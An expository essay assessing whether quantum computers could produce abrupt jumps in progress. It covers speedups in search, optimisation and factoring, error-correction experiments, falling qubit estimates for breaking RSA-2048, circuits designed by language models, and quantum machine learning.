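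Most of Hoefler and colleagues' assumptions favour the quantum computer. They ignore several of its overheads and compare it with only one conventional chip. The main assumption favouring the conventional chip is that it can do the operations within a step in parallel. If it had to do them one at a time, a quantum computer with a square-root speedup could do several thousand multiplications per step without losing its advantage, but Hoefler and colleagues consider that restriction extremely unrealistic.

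They also claim that their conclusions will hold even if quantum hardware improves by several orders of magnitude. This seems too strong if the rival stays a single chip. The crossover time depends on the square of *t*_q, so quantum operations 100 times faster would raise the allowance from 0.2 multiplications to about 2,000. But a rival with 10,000 chips would bring it back to 0.2. Babbush and colleagues similarly found that logic operations a thousand times faster would cut their crossover time for simulated annealing from 880 years to 7.7 hours, though they thought such an improvement would probably need a major breakthrough.

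Getting data in and out is a separate limit. Hoefler and colleagues estimate that their quantum computer could read a billion bits a second, one ten-thousandth of the conventional chip's rate. Loading a terabyte would take the quantum computer over two hours and the conventional chip less than a second. This rules out Grover's example of searching a telephone directory, because an ordinary computer could finish the search before the quantum computer had loaded the list. Quantum search makes sense only if a short program can generate and check the candidates. Hoefler and colleagues therefore recommend problems that need a lot of computation on little data, and consider chemistry and materials science the most promising. They think current algorithms are unlikely to give a useful speedup in weather forecasting, fluid dynamics, or drug design by Grover's search.

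Both papers have authors at companies developing quantum computers (Google and Microsoft), so hostility to the technology is unlikely to explain their pessimism about square-root gains. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) cites later studies of general search and of codebreaking that reached the same conclusion.

### Claims of larger polynomial gains

The most serious replies come from researchers who accept that square-root gains are too small and claim to have found larger ones. In *Threshold for Fault-tolerant Quantum Advantage with the Quantum Approximate Optimization Algorithm*, Omanakuttan, He and colleagues (2025) studied random 8-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving eight variables. Their quantum method raises the amplitudes of good answers in 623 rounds of adjustment and then applies a version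 of Grover's search. The published growth rates imply roughly an *M*⁴ gain over the best conventional solver they tested.

Omanakuttan and colleagues estimate that the crossover, where the quantum computer becomes as fast as the classical one, comes at 179 variables and a running time of 15 hours. At 233 variables, the quantum computer would be 100 times as fast and take 82 hours. A 100-fold gain equals 11.5 years of progress at 49% a year, but the classical computer in this comparison has at most 71 processor cores. The researchers allowed it only as much power as the quantum computer's error-correction calculations would use, and didn't count the power for the rest of the quantum machine. About 7,000 cores could close the 100-fold gap if the work divided perfectly among them. On more optimistic assumptions about quantum hardware, the researchers estimate a crossover at 2.9 hours against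 a supercomputer with 725,760 cores.

The size of the gain also depends on which conventional solver the quantum computer is compared with. Earlier studies of 8-SAT used solvers whose running time grew as 2 to the power of 0.345*n* or 0.42*n*, where *n* is the number of variables. The running time of the solver in this study grows as 2 to the power of 0.176*n*, so a comparison with the older solvers would have made the quantum computer look far better. Random 8-SAT is a test problem, and Omanakuttan and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found no quantum speed-up on structured problems, which are closer to practical ones.

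Incudini and Mazzola (2026), in *Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks*, claim an even larger gain on a sampling problem. The task is to draw likely arrangements of many two-way switches when every switch affects every other. The usual method repeatedly proposes a change and accepts or rejects it. Earlier quantum versions used proposals suited to ordinary computers and got a square-root gain. Incudini and Mazzola generate the proposals by quantum simulation, which raises the estimated gain to about *M*⁶. Under their most optimistic hardware assumptions, the crossover time falls from about 1,000 years to less than a day.

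This result challenges Hoefler and colleagues, who listed this kind of sampling as a dead end. But Incudini and Mazzola estimated the growth rates from exact calculations with only 3 to 10 switches and extended the curves to 50 and beyond, where a small error in the growth rate would make a large difference. They compared their method with the best of a few simple conventional proposal rules, and left more elaborate techniques such as parallel tempering out of their GPU estimates. If physical operations took 20 microseconds instead of the assumed 20 nanoseconds, the formula for an *M*⁶ gain would make the crossover time about 4,000 times longer, or up to a decade.

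### Which uses could show a discontinuity

Factoring is the clearest candidate. The formula for the number field sieve gives very roughly 10³⁵ steps for a 2,048-bit number. Even if each step took only one FLOP, 10,000 H100s at peak speed would need about 500 million years. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, estimate that a suitable quantum computer with a fairly slow 1-millisecond cycle could factor the number in 97 days, and cite an estimate of a week for a faster design. If factoring speed had improved by 49% a year, a 97-day run would be more than 50 years ahead of the trend. For a 4,096-bit number, the lead would probably exceed a century. This would mostly affect encryption, and organisations are already moving to methods designed to resist quantum attack.

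Simulation could produce a jump of similar size and would probably be more useful. If a conventional method's work doubles with each added particle, every particle that only the quantum computer can handle equals 1.7 years of progress at 49% a year. Six such particles would equal ten years of progress, and 58 a century. The gain would be much smaller wherever a good conventional approximation exists, so it has to be checked separately for each material.

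Slow operations could still be a problem. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates that broadly useful work in chemistry, materials and cryptography will need between a billion and a trillion quantum operations. These would take between about 12 days and 32 years if run one after another at a millisecond each.

Optimisation and sampling could join the list if gains of *M*⁴ or more hold up on practical problems and against better conventional methods. Square-root gains are very unlikely to produce a ten-year discontinuity unless quantum operations become about a thousand times faster than current designs allow. None of these jumps would improve the price-performance of ordinary arithmetic. Even the machine that Hoefler and colleagues imagined would be about 50 billion times slower at it than one conventional chip.

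## How close error-corrected quantum computers are

To factor a 2,048-bit number with Shor's algorithm, a quantum computer must perform billions of operations without an uncorrected error. According to *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026), a machine without error correction can perform only thousands. No one expects physical qubits to become a million times more reliable by themselves, so engineers combine many of them into a logical qubit that fails much less often.

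### Checking qubits without reading them

An ordinary computer can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. Qubits can't be copied like this. Suppose a device turns 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Quantum operations act on each part of a superposition separately, so a qubit with amplitudes of 0.6 for 0 and 0.8 for 1 would become a pair with amplitudes of 0.6 for 00 and 0.8 for 11. Two true copies would instead have amplitudes of 0.36 for 00, 0.48 for 01, 0.48 for 10 and 0.64 for 11. The device has only linked the two qubits, so that measuring one determines the result of measuring the other.

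Linked qubits can still help protect against errors. In a three-qubit example, the amplitudes are 0.6 for 000 and 0.8 for 111. Measuring any one qubit would destroy the superposition, but the machine can measure whether the first two match and whether the last two match. Both combinations give the same results, so these checks reveal nothing about the amplitudes. If the first qubit flips, the combinations become 100 and 011. The first two qubits no longer match but the last two do, which identifies the first qubit as the one that flipped.

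Qubits can also have sign errors, in which an amplitude of 0.8 becomes −0.8, and these need a second kind of check. Very small errors are no harder to correct, because a check forces a slightly disturbed qubit either back to its correct state or into a complete flip, which the machine can then undo.

### The threshold

A code's distance, *d*, measures how much protection it gives. Codes of distance 3, 5 and 7 can correct one, two and three errors at a time. Larger codes need more qubits and more checks, however, and all of these can fail too. Whether the extra protection outweighs the extra errors depends on how reliable the parts are. For the codes in the experiments below, theory gives

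logical error rate ∝ (*p* / *p*_th)^((*d* + 1)/2)

where *p* is the chance that a physical component fails and *p*_th is the threshold. The exponent is the smallest number of simultaneous errors that defeats the code.

Each step up in distance, from 3 to 5 or from 5 to 7, therefore divides the logical error rate by *p*_th / *p*, called the suppression factor. If the threshold is 1% and components fail 0.1% of the time, the factor is 10. If they fail 2% of the time, the factor is 0.5, so each step doubles the error rate.

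### Storing one logical qubit

Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, gave the first clear evidence that larger codes could work better in practice. Willow has 105 superconducting qubits, which are small electrical circuits cooled to near absolute zero. Google's engineers stored a single logical qubit in codes of distance 3, 5 and 7, and the error rate fell 2.1-fold with each increase in distance. The distance-7 code used 101 qubits and had an error rate of 0.143% per round of checks. The logical qubit lasted 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip.

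In 2025 a group at Harvard also found a suppression factor of about two, using up to 448 atoms held and moved by laser beams. That test covered only four rounds of checks. The machine's main contribution was performing all the types of logical operation that a general-purpose quantum computer needs. Cain and colleagues note that each round of checks took several milliseconds, compared with about one microsecond on Willow.

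The largest suppression factor so far comes from Helios, a Quantinuum machine with 98 electrically charged barium atoms. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) stored a logical qubit for 20 rounds at a time and counted how often its final value was wrong.

| Distance | Physical qubits | Tests | Failures | Errors per million rounds |
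|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 550 |
| 5 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 38 |
| 7 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 |

The fitted suppression factor is 12, with a likely range of 10 to 15. The figure of five errors per million is based on only three failures, so the true rate could easily be nearly twice as high or half as high. Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction* gives 772 errors per million for Willow, which is lower than Google's 2024 figure and probably comes from a later run. Even compared with that lower figure, Helios's error rate is about 150 times lower.

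Part of Helios's advantage comes from a fix for leakage, which happens when an atom slips out of the two states that represent 0 and 1. A leaked atom can spread errors to its neighbours. Lavasani and colleagues used laser pulses to push leaked atoms back into those states, which reduced the logical error rate by a factor of four at distance 3 and eight at distance 5.

They also worked out the corrections after the experiment. A useful machine has to work them out while it runs, because later operations depend on earlier corrections. One of the faster programs they tried was about as accurate and could have kept up with Helios, so correcting errors during the run is probably not a serious obstacle for such a slow machine.

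### Extrapolating to a useful machine

The suppression factor allows a rough estimate of how large a logical qubit has to be. A reasonable target is one error in a trillion rounds, which is roughly the level the start-up Iceberg Quantum uses for factoring 2,048-bit numbers, according to the Czech news site Lupa.cz. Helios's error rate at distance 7 is about 5 million times higher than this. Each increase of 2 in the distance reduces the rate by a factor of 12. Six increases would reduce it by a factor of about 3 million, which is not quite enough, and seven by about 36 million, so the code needs distance 21.

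In this family of codes, a logical qubit of distance *d* takes (3*d*² − 1)/2 physical qubits, including those used for checks, so distance 21 takes 661. The same calculation for Willow, starting from its 2024 results, gives 28 more steps, to distance 63, and about 7,900 physical qubits.

The target may be too lenient, because a week-long run with 1,400 logical qubits and one-microsecond rounds has nearly 10¹⁵ opportunities for error. Aiming for one error in 10¹⁵ raises Helios's requirement to distance 25 and 937 qubits, a modest increase for a thousandfold improvement. The requirement is also not very sensitive to the suppression factor. If the factor were 7 instead of 12, the original target would need distance 23 and 793 qubits.

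Whether errors keep falling at the same rate matters more. The extrapolation assumes that a much larger machine would be as reliable as Helios, and that errors would hit qubits more or less independently. Lavasani and colleagues attribute 36% of the remaining error to qubits degrading while they wait, mostly in connection with moving atoms around, and a larger machine might have to move them further. They saw no sign of errors that persisted over many rounds, but their tests were too short to reveal rare events. When Google's engineers tested a simpler code at distances up to 29, they found error bursts that hit many qubits together about once an hour, or every 3 billion rounds. Bursts at that rate would be over 300 times too frequent for the one-in-a-trillion target, and increasing the distance may not help.

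At 661 physical qubits per logical qubit, 1,400 logical qubits would require about 925,000 physical qubits. Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories, who was not involved in the Helios work, likewise told reporters that a scaled-up version could be useful with fewer than a million qubits. But speed would be a problem, because a round of error correction on Helios seems to take several milliseconds. A program that takes a week at one microsecond per round would take nearly 60 years at three milliseconds per round.

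### Computing with logical qubits

A qubit that holds its state in storage can still develop errors during a calculation. Lavasani and colleagues tested this by running random operations on two logical qubits. The error rate was about 700 per million operations at distance 3 and 70 per million at distance 5. This tenfold reduction is similar to the one for storage, but its margin of error is much wider. Helios does not have enough physical qubits to run the test with two logical qubits of distance 7.

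These tests used only Clifford gates, a limited set of operations that ordinary computers can simulate efficiently. To outperform ordinary computers, a quantum computer also needs other gates, such as T gates, which shift a qubit's phase by an eighth of a turn, or Toffoli gates, which flip one qubit if two others are both 1. Most codes offer no direct way to perform these gates on logical qubits, so the machine has to prepare special "magic states" in a separate area, check them and use one or more for each gate. The Harvard machine has demonstrated the necessary ingredients, but nobody has run a program with anything close to the billion Toffoli gates that factoring needs.

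An experiment that IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced in July is much further from that goal than it looks. The announcement described 70 logical qubits that carried out 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates. But the experiment used only 97 physical qubits, 70 for data and 27 for checks. With so few checks, the machine could detect many errors but not correct them, so the researchers discarded every run in which a check failed.

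In *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a revised version of the experiment with 64 data qubits and 12 check qubits. About one run in 2,600 passed error detection and was kept. These runs behaved as if the error rate per operation were ten times lower. If a program were twice as long, only about one run in 7 million would pass, and collecting the same 1,389 results would take at least 26 days instead of 14.5 minutes. Error detection would therefore be hopeless for a billion operations, and Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that it does not scale indefinitely.

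### What happened to the supremacy claims

The IBM experiment was meant to do something no ordinary computer could match, useful or not. Google had claimed to do this in 2019 with a 53-qubit chip. Google's engineers ran random sequences of operations and measured the qubits, which gave strings of 0s and 1s, some more likely than others. The task was to produce strings with the right probabilities. The chip took 200 seconds, and Google estimated that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years.

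That estimate applied to one particular method. *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (Qiu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes how the time fell. Other researchers soon estimated two and a half days on a supercomputer. Better methods cut the actual time to days on a small group of GPUs, then hours, then minutes. Within about five years, ordinary computers were producing better samples than Google's chip in less time.

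If speed at this task had been improving by 49% a year, Google's original estimate would have put its chip 53 years ahead of the trend. The estimate of two and a half days would have cut that lead to 17 years, and the final result eliminated it. Nearly all of the reduction came from better algorithms rather than better hardware.

The 2019 experiment was also hard to verify. If no ordinary computer can do the calculation, none can directly check the answer, so Google had to extrapolate from easier cases. Martiel and colleagues found a partial way around this. They started with a program made only of Clifford gates, whose output they could check, and then added T gates where they would not disturb the error checks. This let them prove, under fairly weak assumptions about the noise, that the harder program's fidelity, a measure of how close a quantum state is to the intended one, was at least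 0.349, where 1 is a perfect match.

IBM's research director said at the announcement that "we are now firmly in the quantum advantage era". The claim for the original 70-qubit run lasted about two weeks, until Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026), in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, calculated the exact probabilities of all 2,051 of the run's results in 37 minutes on 256 H100 GPUs. IBM's qubits were in a line, so the calculation could move along the line instead of forwards in time. This kept the largest table to 2³⁵ entries, whereas a full description of 70 qubits would have 2⁷⁰.

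IBM and its partners responded by joining the ends of the line into a ring, which blocked this method. No one matched the ring version until November, when Qiu and colleagues did so with only eight GPUs.

| | Revised IBM run | Eight Nvidia H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 1,389 | 1,389 |
| Time | 870 seconds | 864 seconds |
| Fidelity | At least 0.349 | At least 0.908 |

Qiu and colleagues think the feature that made the experiment checkable also made it easier to simulate. Good error checks cover most of the early part of the program, so most of the T gates had to go near the end, where they make simulation only slightly harder. Only one of the 314 T gates was in the first 50 of the 73 layers. They stress that this trade-off is not universal, and future experiments may avoid it.

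Qiu and colleagues also took 21 minutes to reproduce an earlier 70-qubit IBM run without T gates inside the program, for which the experimenters had estimated conventional running times of up to 10²⁵ seconds. The method's memory requirement doubles with every two extra qubits, so they expect it to become impractical somewhere between 80 and 90 qubits.

The lasting contribution of the 2026 experiments is therefore the measurement of quality. The simulation by Manabe and colleagues refuted the claim about speed but agreed with IBM's claim about fidelity. A quantum computer that stays ahead on this kind of task may well appear soon, but it would be weak evidence of an abrupt gain until other researchers had spent a few years trying to match it.

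### The falling cost of breaking RSA-2048

Estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break RSA-2048, the version of RSA encryption that uses 2,048-bit numbers, have fallen much faster than quantum hardware has grown. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. In 2025, with the same assumptions about hardware, Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million qubits, though the computation would take longer, at just under a week.

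*Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Gidney's 2025 design reduced the number of qubits needed. The 2019 design did arithmetic on full-length numbers and needed about 6,200 logical qubits. The 2025 design works with remainders after division by some 20,000 small primes, which takes far less space. It needs about 1,400 logical qubits, but 6.4 billion Toffoli gates instead of 2.7 billion. It also stores idle qubits more densely and prepares magic states more efficiently.

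Several estimates from 2026 are even lower. The table includes qubit-days, the number of physical qubits multiplied by the running time in days, because designers can often reduce one by increasing the other.

| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time | Qubit-days | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 6.7 million | 0.1% errors, 1-microsecond rounds, links between neighbours |
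| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Up to 7 million | The same |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | 102,000 | 97 days | 9.9 million | 0.1% errors, 1-millisecond rounds, movable atoms |
| Iceberg Quantum, 2026 | 72,000 | 3.7 days | 270,000 | 0.1% errors, codes that link more distant qubits |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | 22,593 | 3.1 days | 71,000 | 0.05% sign errors, 1-microsecond rounds, almost no bit flips |

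The later designs need fewer qubits mainly because they run for longer, and the fall from 20 million qubits to 102,000 did not reduce the qubit-days. A machine with fewer qubits should still be easier to build, but the fall in qubit count overstates the progress. Cain and colleagues also describe machines with only 11,000 to 14,000 qubits, which would probably take decades to factor the number.

Most of the 2026 designs save physical qubits by packing many logical qubits into one large code. One code that Cain and colleagues designed holds 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 physical ones. That is fewer than four physical qubits per logical qubit, compared with 661 in the extrapolation from Helios. Such codes require links between distant qubits, which movable atoms can provide but a chip with fixed wiring can't easily provide. Calculating with logical qubits that share a code is also harder, and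 nobody has demonstrated it near this scale.

The estimate by Pappalardo and colleagues depends on cat qubits, superconducting circuits that rarely flip between 0 and 1, so the machine can mainly correct sign errors. But their main design needs each qubit to go about 100 years without a flip. They say even the two months needed for a smaller task is far longer than anything measured so far. If qubits flipped about once an hour, the estimate would double to about 45,000 qubits. Their design can also run much faster with more qubits, taking 1.25 hours with about 611,000.

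Both this paper and the one by Cain and colleagues have authors at companies developing the hardware. None of the estimates is a measurement. Cain and colleagues assume that rounds of checks run several times faster than they did on the Harvard machine, and Iceberg Quantum's figures come from simulations.

Between 2019 and 2026, the estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 on a superconducting machine with ordinary error rates fell from 20 million to about 72,000, a factor of nearly 280. Google's chips only doubled in size, from 53 qubits to 105, though the qubits became much better. Most of the progress has therefore been theoretical. Other groups have larger devices, including an array of 6,100 trapped atoms, but that array has not yet performed any computation.

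### Circuits designed by language models

Some of the latest savings come from AI. Lupa.cz reports that researchers at Harvard, Anthropic (an AI developer) and QuEra (which builds neutral-atom computers) used language models to design quantum programs. The models wrote complete programs, a conventional simulator tested them, and the models then tried to improve the results. The paper is probably *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (October 2026), which *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026) cites.

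On eight tasks, the combined requirement for qubits and running time fell by a factor of between 4 and more than 9,100 compared with published designs. For one task, decoding a type of error-correcting code, the number of qubits fell from about 190,000 to under 2,400. The gains came mostly from new ways of organising the calculation, such as reconstructing intermediate results when needed instead of storing them all.

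The largest gains are probably due as much to weaknesses in the published designs as to the language models, because few people had tried to optimise some of these tasks. Factoring is a better test, since experts have worked on it for decades. Li and colleagues used a language model to search for improvements to Gidney's 2025 design. The biggest saving came from looking up values for as many as 24 primes at once instead of one at a time. In their best design, the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates is 70% lower than in Gidney's. The design brings the number of Toffoli gates just below a billion for the first time, but needs 2,433 logical qubits.

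Some shortcuts in these designs cause errors about once in 10 billion cases. Random tests would almost never find these errors, so Li and colleagues worked out mathematical limits on how often they could happen. They tested the rest of the program by simulation.

A separate group worked on the lower-level physical operations that protect logical qubits. *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits* (2026) reports a two-qubit logical gate that takes 16 steps, compared with 84 in a published design. Stronger language models found record-breaking designs much more often than weaker ones in these searches, so better models may bring further savings. Algorithms like these can reduce the size of the machine engineers have to build, but they do not make its qubits more reliable.

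### How large a jump factoring would be

Researchers using conventional computers factored a 330-bit RSA number in 1991, a 512-bit one in 1999, a 768-bit one in 2009 and an 829-bit one in 2020. Suppose, as an illustration, that a quantum computer factors a 2,048-bit one in 2035. The table applies AI Impacts' method to this increase from 829 to 2,048 bits.

| Earlier trend | Years needed on the trend | Size of the jump, in years |
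|---|---|---|
| Key size, exponential, 1991–2020 (3.2% a year) | 28 | 13 |
| Computation needed, growing 49% a year | 66 | 51 |
| Key size, straight line, 1991–2020 (17 bits a year) | 71 | 56 |
| Key size, straight line, 2009–2020 (6 bits a year) | 200 | 190 |

The exponential curve fits worst, because growth in key size has slowed over time and an exponential curve steepens. The slow progress since 2009 may partly reflect a lack of interest in setting records, so the 190-year figure is probably too high. The estimate based on computation uses the formula for the number field sieve, which implies that factoring a 2,048-bit number takes about 200 billion times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one. This estimate is close to the one from the straight line through all the records. A jump of 50 to 60 years therefore seems the most reasonable estimate. AI Impacts would class that as moderate,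 and almost certainly as robust.

The jump could also happen with little visible build-up. Quantum computers have so far used Shor's algorithm to factor only tiny numbers such as 15 and 21, so they don't yet appear in the factoring record. Pappalardo and colleagues propose an intermediate test, a related 512-bit codebreaking problem that conventional computers can already solve. They estimate that solving it would take 6,656 cat qubits and 21 minutes. RSA-2048 would take only 3.4 times as many qubits, although each would have to go about 600 times as long without a flip. A fairly small increase in size could therefore take a quantum computer from solving problems that are easy for conventional machines to being half a century ahead of them.

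## Quantum computers and machine learning

A quantum computer could put codebreaking half a century ahead of its trend without improving AI at all. It might help AI by speeding up calculations with matrices. Running a neural network is mostly matrix arithmetic, and simpler kinds of machine learning, such as fitting a line to data, amount to solving linear equations. Thirty qubits have about a billion amplitudes, enough to represent a list of a billion numbers. Researchers have long hoped that quantum computers could process such lists very quickly.

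### The 2009 algorithm for linear equations

Hopes for quantum machine learning largely began with *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, 2008; published in a journal in 2009). Their algorithm solves equations of the form *Ax* = *b* for the list of unknowns *x*, given the matrix *A* and the list *b*. It starts with a quantum state whose amplitudes are proportional to *b* and ends with one whose amplitudes are proportional to *x*.

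Suppose the equations are *x*₁ = 0.6 and 0.5*x*₂ = 0.8, so the answers are 0.6 and 1.6. A qubit starts with amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8. The program should double the second amplitude, but it can only shrink amplitudes, so it halves the first instead, which leaves 0.3 and 0.8, the right ratio. This step works only 73% of the time (0.3² + 0.8²), and the program has to start again when it fails. In realistic problems, each equation mixes several unknowns, so the program uses a Fourier transform, as Shor's algorithm does, to split *b* into patterns that the matrix only stretches or shrinks. It then divides each pattern by the factor by which the matrix scales it.

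The ratio of the largest factor to the smallest is the condition number, κ. If κ is very large, the program may have to shrink nearly all of the state, and it will rarely succeed. Leaving out constants and slowly growing terms, the running times are

quantum steps = log₂(*N*) × *s*² × κ² / ε

conventional steps = *N* × *s* × √κ × ln(1/ε)

where *N* is the number of unknowns, *s* is the number of non-zero entries in each row of the matrix, and ε is the error. The conventional formula is for a standard method on a favourable type of matrix. The quantum computer gains enormously as *N* grows, but only if the matrix is mostly zeros and κ stays small.

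The user also cannot see the whole answer. *Quantum algorithms* (2015) stresses that the algorithm takes one quantum state as input and produces another as output, and that its offshoots in data fitting and machine learning do the same. Reading out all *N* unknowns would take at least *N* runs, which would cancel the speedup, so the user has to settle for a summary. For example, *New Developments in Quantum Algorithms* (2010) notes that if every unknown is 1 or −1, the output state is enough to estimate what share of them are −1.

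Within these limits, the speed-up is probably real. Harrow and colleagues proved that any quantum computation can be rewritten as a set of linear equations of this kind. A conventional algorithm that estimated such summaries equally fast could therefore simulate every quantum computer efficiently, which few theorists think possible.

### Loading the data

The formulas assume that the program can prepare *b* and look up entries of *A* in almost no time. The table shows what happens without that assumption, for κ = 100, ten non-zero entries per row and an error of 1%. A quantum operation takes 10 microseconds, as Hoefler, Häner and Troyer assumed, and the conventional chip does 10¹⁰ steps a second. The last column gives the time needed to put *b* into the amplitudes one number at a time, using one operation for each.

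| Unknowns | Quantum computer, free loading | One conventional chip | Loading *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 8 hours | 46 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| 10¹⁵ | 14 hours | 1.5 years | 320 years |
| 10¹⁸ | 17 hours | 1,500 years | 320,000 years |

If loading *b* took no time, the quantum computer would be about 900 times faster than one conventional chip at 10¹⁵ unknowns, which equals 17 years of progress at 49% a year. But loading takes 10 microseconds per unknown, while the conventional chip solves the equations in about 46 nanoseconds per unknown. At any size, the conventional chip would finish the whole calculation in less than 1/200 of the time the quantum computer needs to load *b*. Measurement destroys the quantum state, so *b* would also have to be loaded again for every run. Later versions of the algorithm need far fewer steps, but they do not shorten the loading.

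Loading data into a quantum computer takes little computation when a short formula generates the data, as it can when engineers divide a physical system into a very fine grid. Machine learning usually uses records of what people wrote, bought or photographed, which no short formula generates.

Quantum random access memory (QRAM) would be a hardware solution, storing the data and letting a program look up many addresses in superposition, but a store of a billion numbers would need at least about a billion quantum components. Another problem, according to Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, is that the conventional processors needed to control such a memory and correct its errors could often solve the original problem by themselves.

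### Tang's conventional algorithm

One of the most promising proposals used a quantum computer to recommend products. The input was a huge table of which users like which products, with most entries missing, and the quantum algorithm seemed exponentially faster than any conventional one. In 2018 Ewin Tang described a conventional algorithm that did the same job with at most a polynomial slowdown. Scott Aaronson explained the problem and announced her result in his blog post *Customers who liked this quantum recommendation engine might also like its dequantization*.

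The quantum algorithm relied on storing the data in a tree that keeps running totals of squares. If a user rates two products 3 and 4, the squares are 9 and 16, which add up to 25, so a conventional computer can use the totals to pick the second product 16 times out of 25, or 64% of the time. Measuring a qubit with amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8 gives the same odds. The tree that made loading fast for the quantum computer also let a conventional computer draw samples with the same odds.

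Tang's algorithm also needs the data to be low-rank, meaning a few underlying patterns, such as a taste for horror films, explain most of the table. Quantum proposals often make this assumption because getting information out of a quantum computer is hard, and low-rank data give a signal strong enough to measure. Tang showed that a signal this strong must also appear in very small samples of the data, where a conventional computer can find it.

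Researchers have since matched several other quantum learning algorithms with conventional ones in this way. *The vast world of quantum advantage* uses the term "pseudo-advantage" for a quantum gain that disappears when someone finds an overlooked conventional method. Tang's approach does not match the 2009 algorithm, which can handle sparse matrices that are not low-rank. But it makes claims of exponential speedups for recommendation and similar tasks hard to believe unless the comparison gives the conventional computer equally convenient access to the data.

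### Flat training landscapes

Other researchers tried to copy neural networks more directly. They built quantum circuits whose operations have adjustable angles and trained them by changing the angles to reduce an error, much as ordinary training changes a neural network's weights. These circuits don't need a large matrix in memory, and small ones run on existing quantum computers.

Training fails when the slopes are too small to measure. In 2018 a group at Google described how, in many circuits, the effect of changing one angle shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits. A circuit with many random angles spreads its state over so many combinations of 0s and 1s that one angle hardly affects the average result. Researchers call the resulting flat regions barren plateaus.

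Suppose the typical slope for a circuit of *n* qubits is 1/2^(*n*/2), which is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ at 50 qubits. Random variation between measurements would hide a slope this small unless the computer averaged around 10¹⁵ runs. At a million runs a second, measuring the slope for a single angle would take about 36 years, and the program would then have to change the angle slightly and measure again.

Some circuits avoid the problem because they are shallow or have a special structure, but many of these may be easy for conventional computers to simulate. Zhao and colleagues describe an active debate over whether every trainable quantum circuit is easy to simulate in this way. They also cite work showing that such circuits can have exponentially many poor solutions where training gets stuck.

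### A small quantum computer for massive data

In April 2026, Zhao and colleagues at Caltech, Google, MIT and the quantum computing company Oratomic published a proof that is now the strongest case for quantum machine learning. They proved that a small quantum computer can do some common kinds of data analysis for which any conventional computer, given the same number of samples, would need exponentially more memory. The team includes three of the Google researchers who had argued that square-root speed-ups were too small to be useful.

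The method, called quantum oracle sketching, takes in samples one at a time. The computer uses each one to change its quantum state slightly and then discards the sample, so it never stores the data. Suppose there are four addresses, each labelled 0 or 1, and the program needs to reverse the sign of the amplitude at every address labelled 1. Grover's search uses this kind of look-up. Reversing the sign means rotating the amplitude by 180 degrees. If 4,000 random samples arrive, each address comes up about 1,000 times, so the computer rotates the amplitude at an address by 0.18 degrees whenever a sample shows that its label is 1. The rotations at each address labelled 1 typically add up to within 5 degrees of 180.

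Random data would normally disturb a quantum state too much for this to work. In general, an accurate look-up over *N* addresses built from random rotations would need about *N*² samples, which would wipe out any advantage. Zhao and colleagues designed rotations that each affect only one address, so errors at different addresses do not build on one another, and about *N* samples are enough. A program that makes *Q* look-ups needs

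samples = *N* × *Q*² / ε

up to a constant. Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI* calls the *Q*² the fundamental price of turning ordinary data into quantum look-ups, and the researchers proved that no method can avoid it.

With look-ups available, the quantum computer can run modern variants of the 2009 algorithm. It then measures the resulting state many times to build a small conventional model, which can classify new examples without the quantum computer. The measurements preserve the sign of each answer, which determines, for instance, whether the model classifies a film review as positive or negative.

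### What the proof covers

The proof that conventional computers need more memory relies on a problem in which each useful fact is spread over separate batches of noisy samples. To piece a fact together, a computer has to carry information from one batch to the next, and a computer with *S* bits of memory can carry only *S* bits each time. If a conventional computer would need *Q*_C look-ups to solve the problem, then to succeed with as many samples as the quantum computer uses, it needs memory of at least about

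*Q*_C / *Q*²

For Grover's search, *Q*_C is about *N* and *Q* is about √*N*, so the ratio is about 1 and there is no advantage. An advantage requires a more than quadratic speedup. Zhao and colleagues used Forrelation, the problem of determining how closely one function matches the Fourier transform of another. A quantum computer can solve it with a fixed number of look-ups, while a conventional one needs nearly *N*.

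They then recast this problem as three ordinary tasks: estimating a property of the solution to linear equations, classifying items into two groups, and principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most. To classify items with *D* features each, a conventional computer needs memory of at least about *D*⁰·⁹⁹, while the number of qubits a quantum computer needs grows only as a power of log *D*. If the data keep changing while the rule behind them stays the same, a conventional computer with less memory also needs vastly more samples.

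Unlike the quantum advantage in factoring, this result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture about what conventional computers can do quickly. It would hold even if they could run every quantum algorithm with only a polynomial slowdown. But the examples that are hard for conventional computers are artificial. The quantum method works on any dataset that meets its conditions, such as having mostly zero entries. The memory limit applies to conventional programs that must also handle every such dataset. A conventional program designed for film reviews might need much less memory.

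### Tests on real datasets

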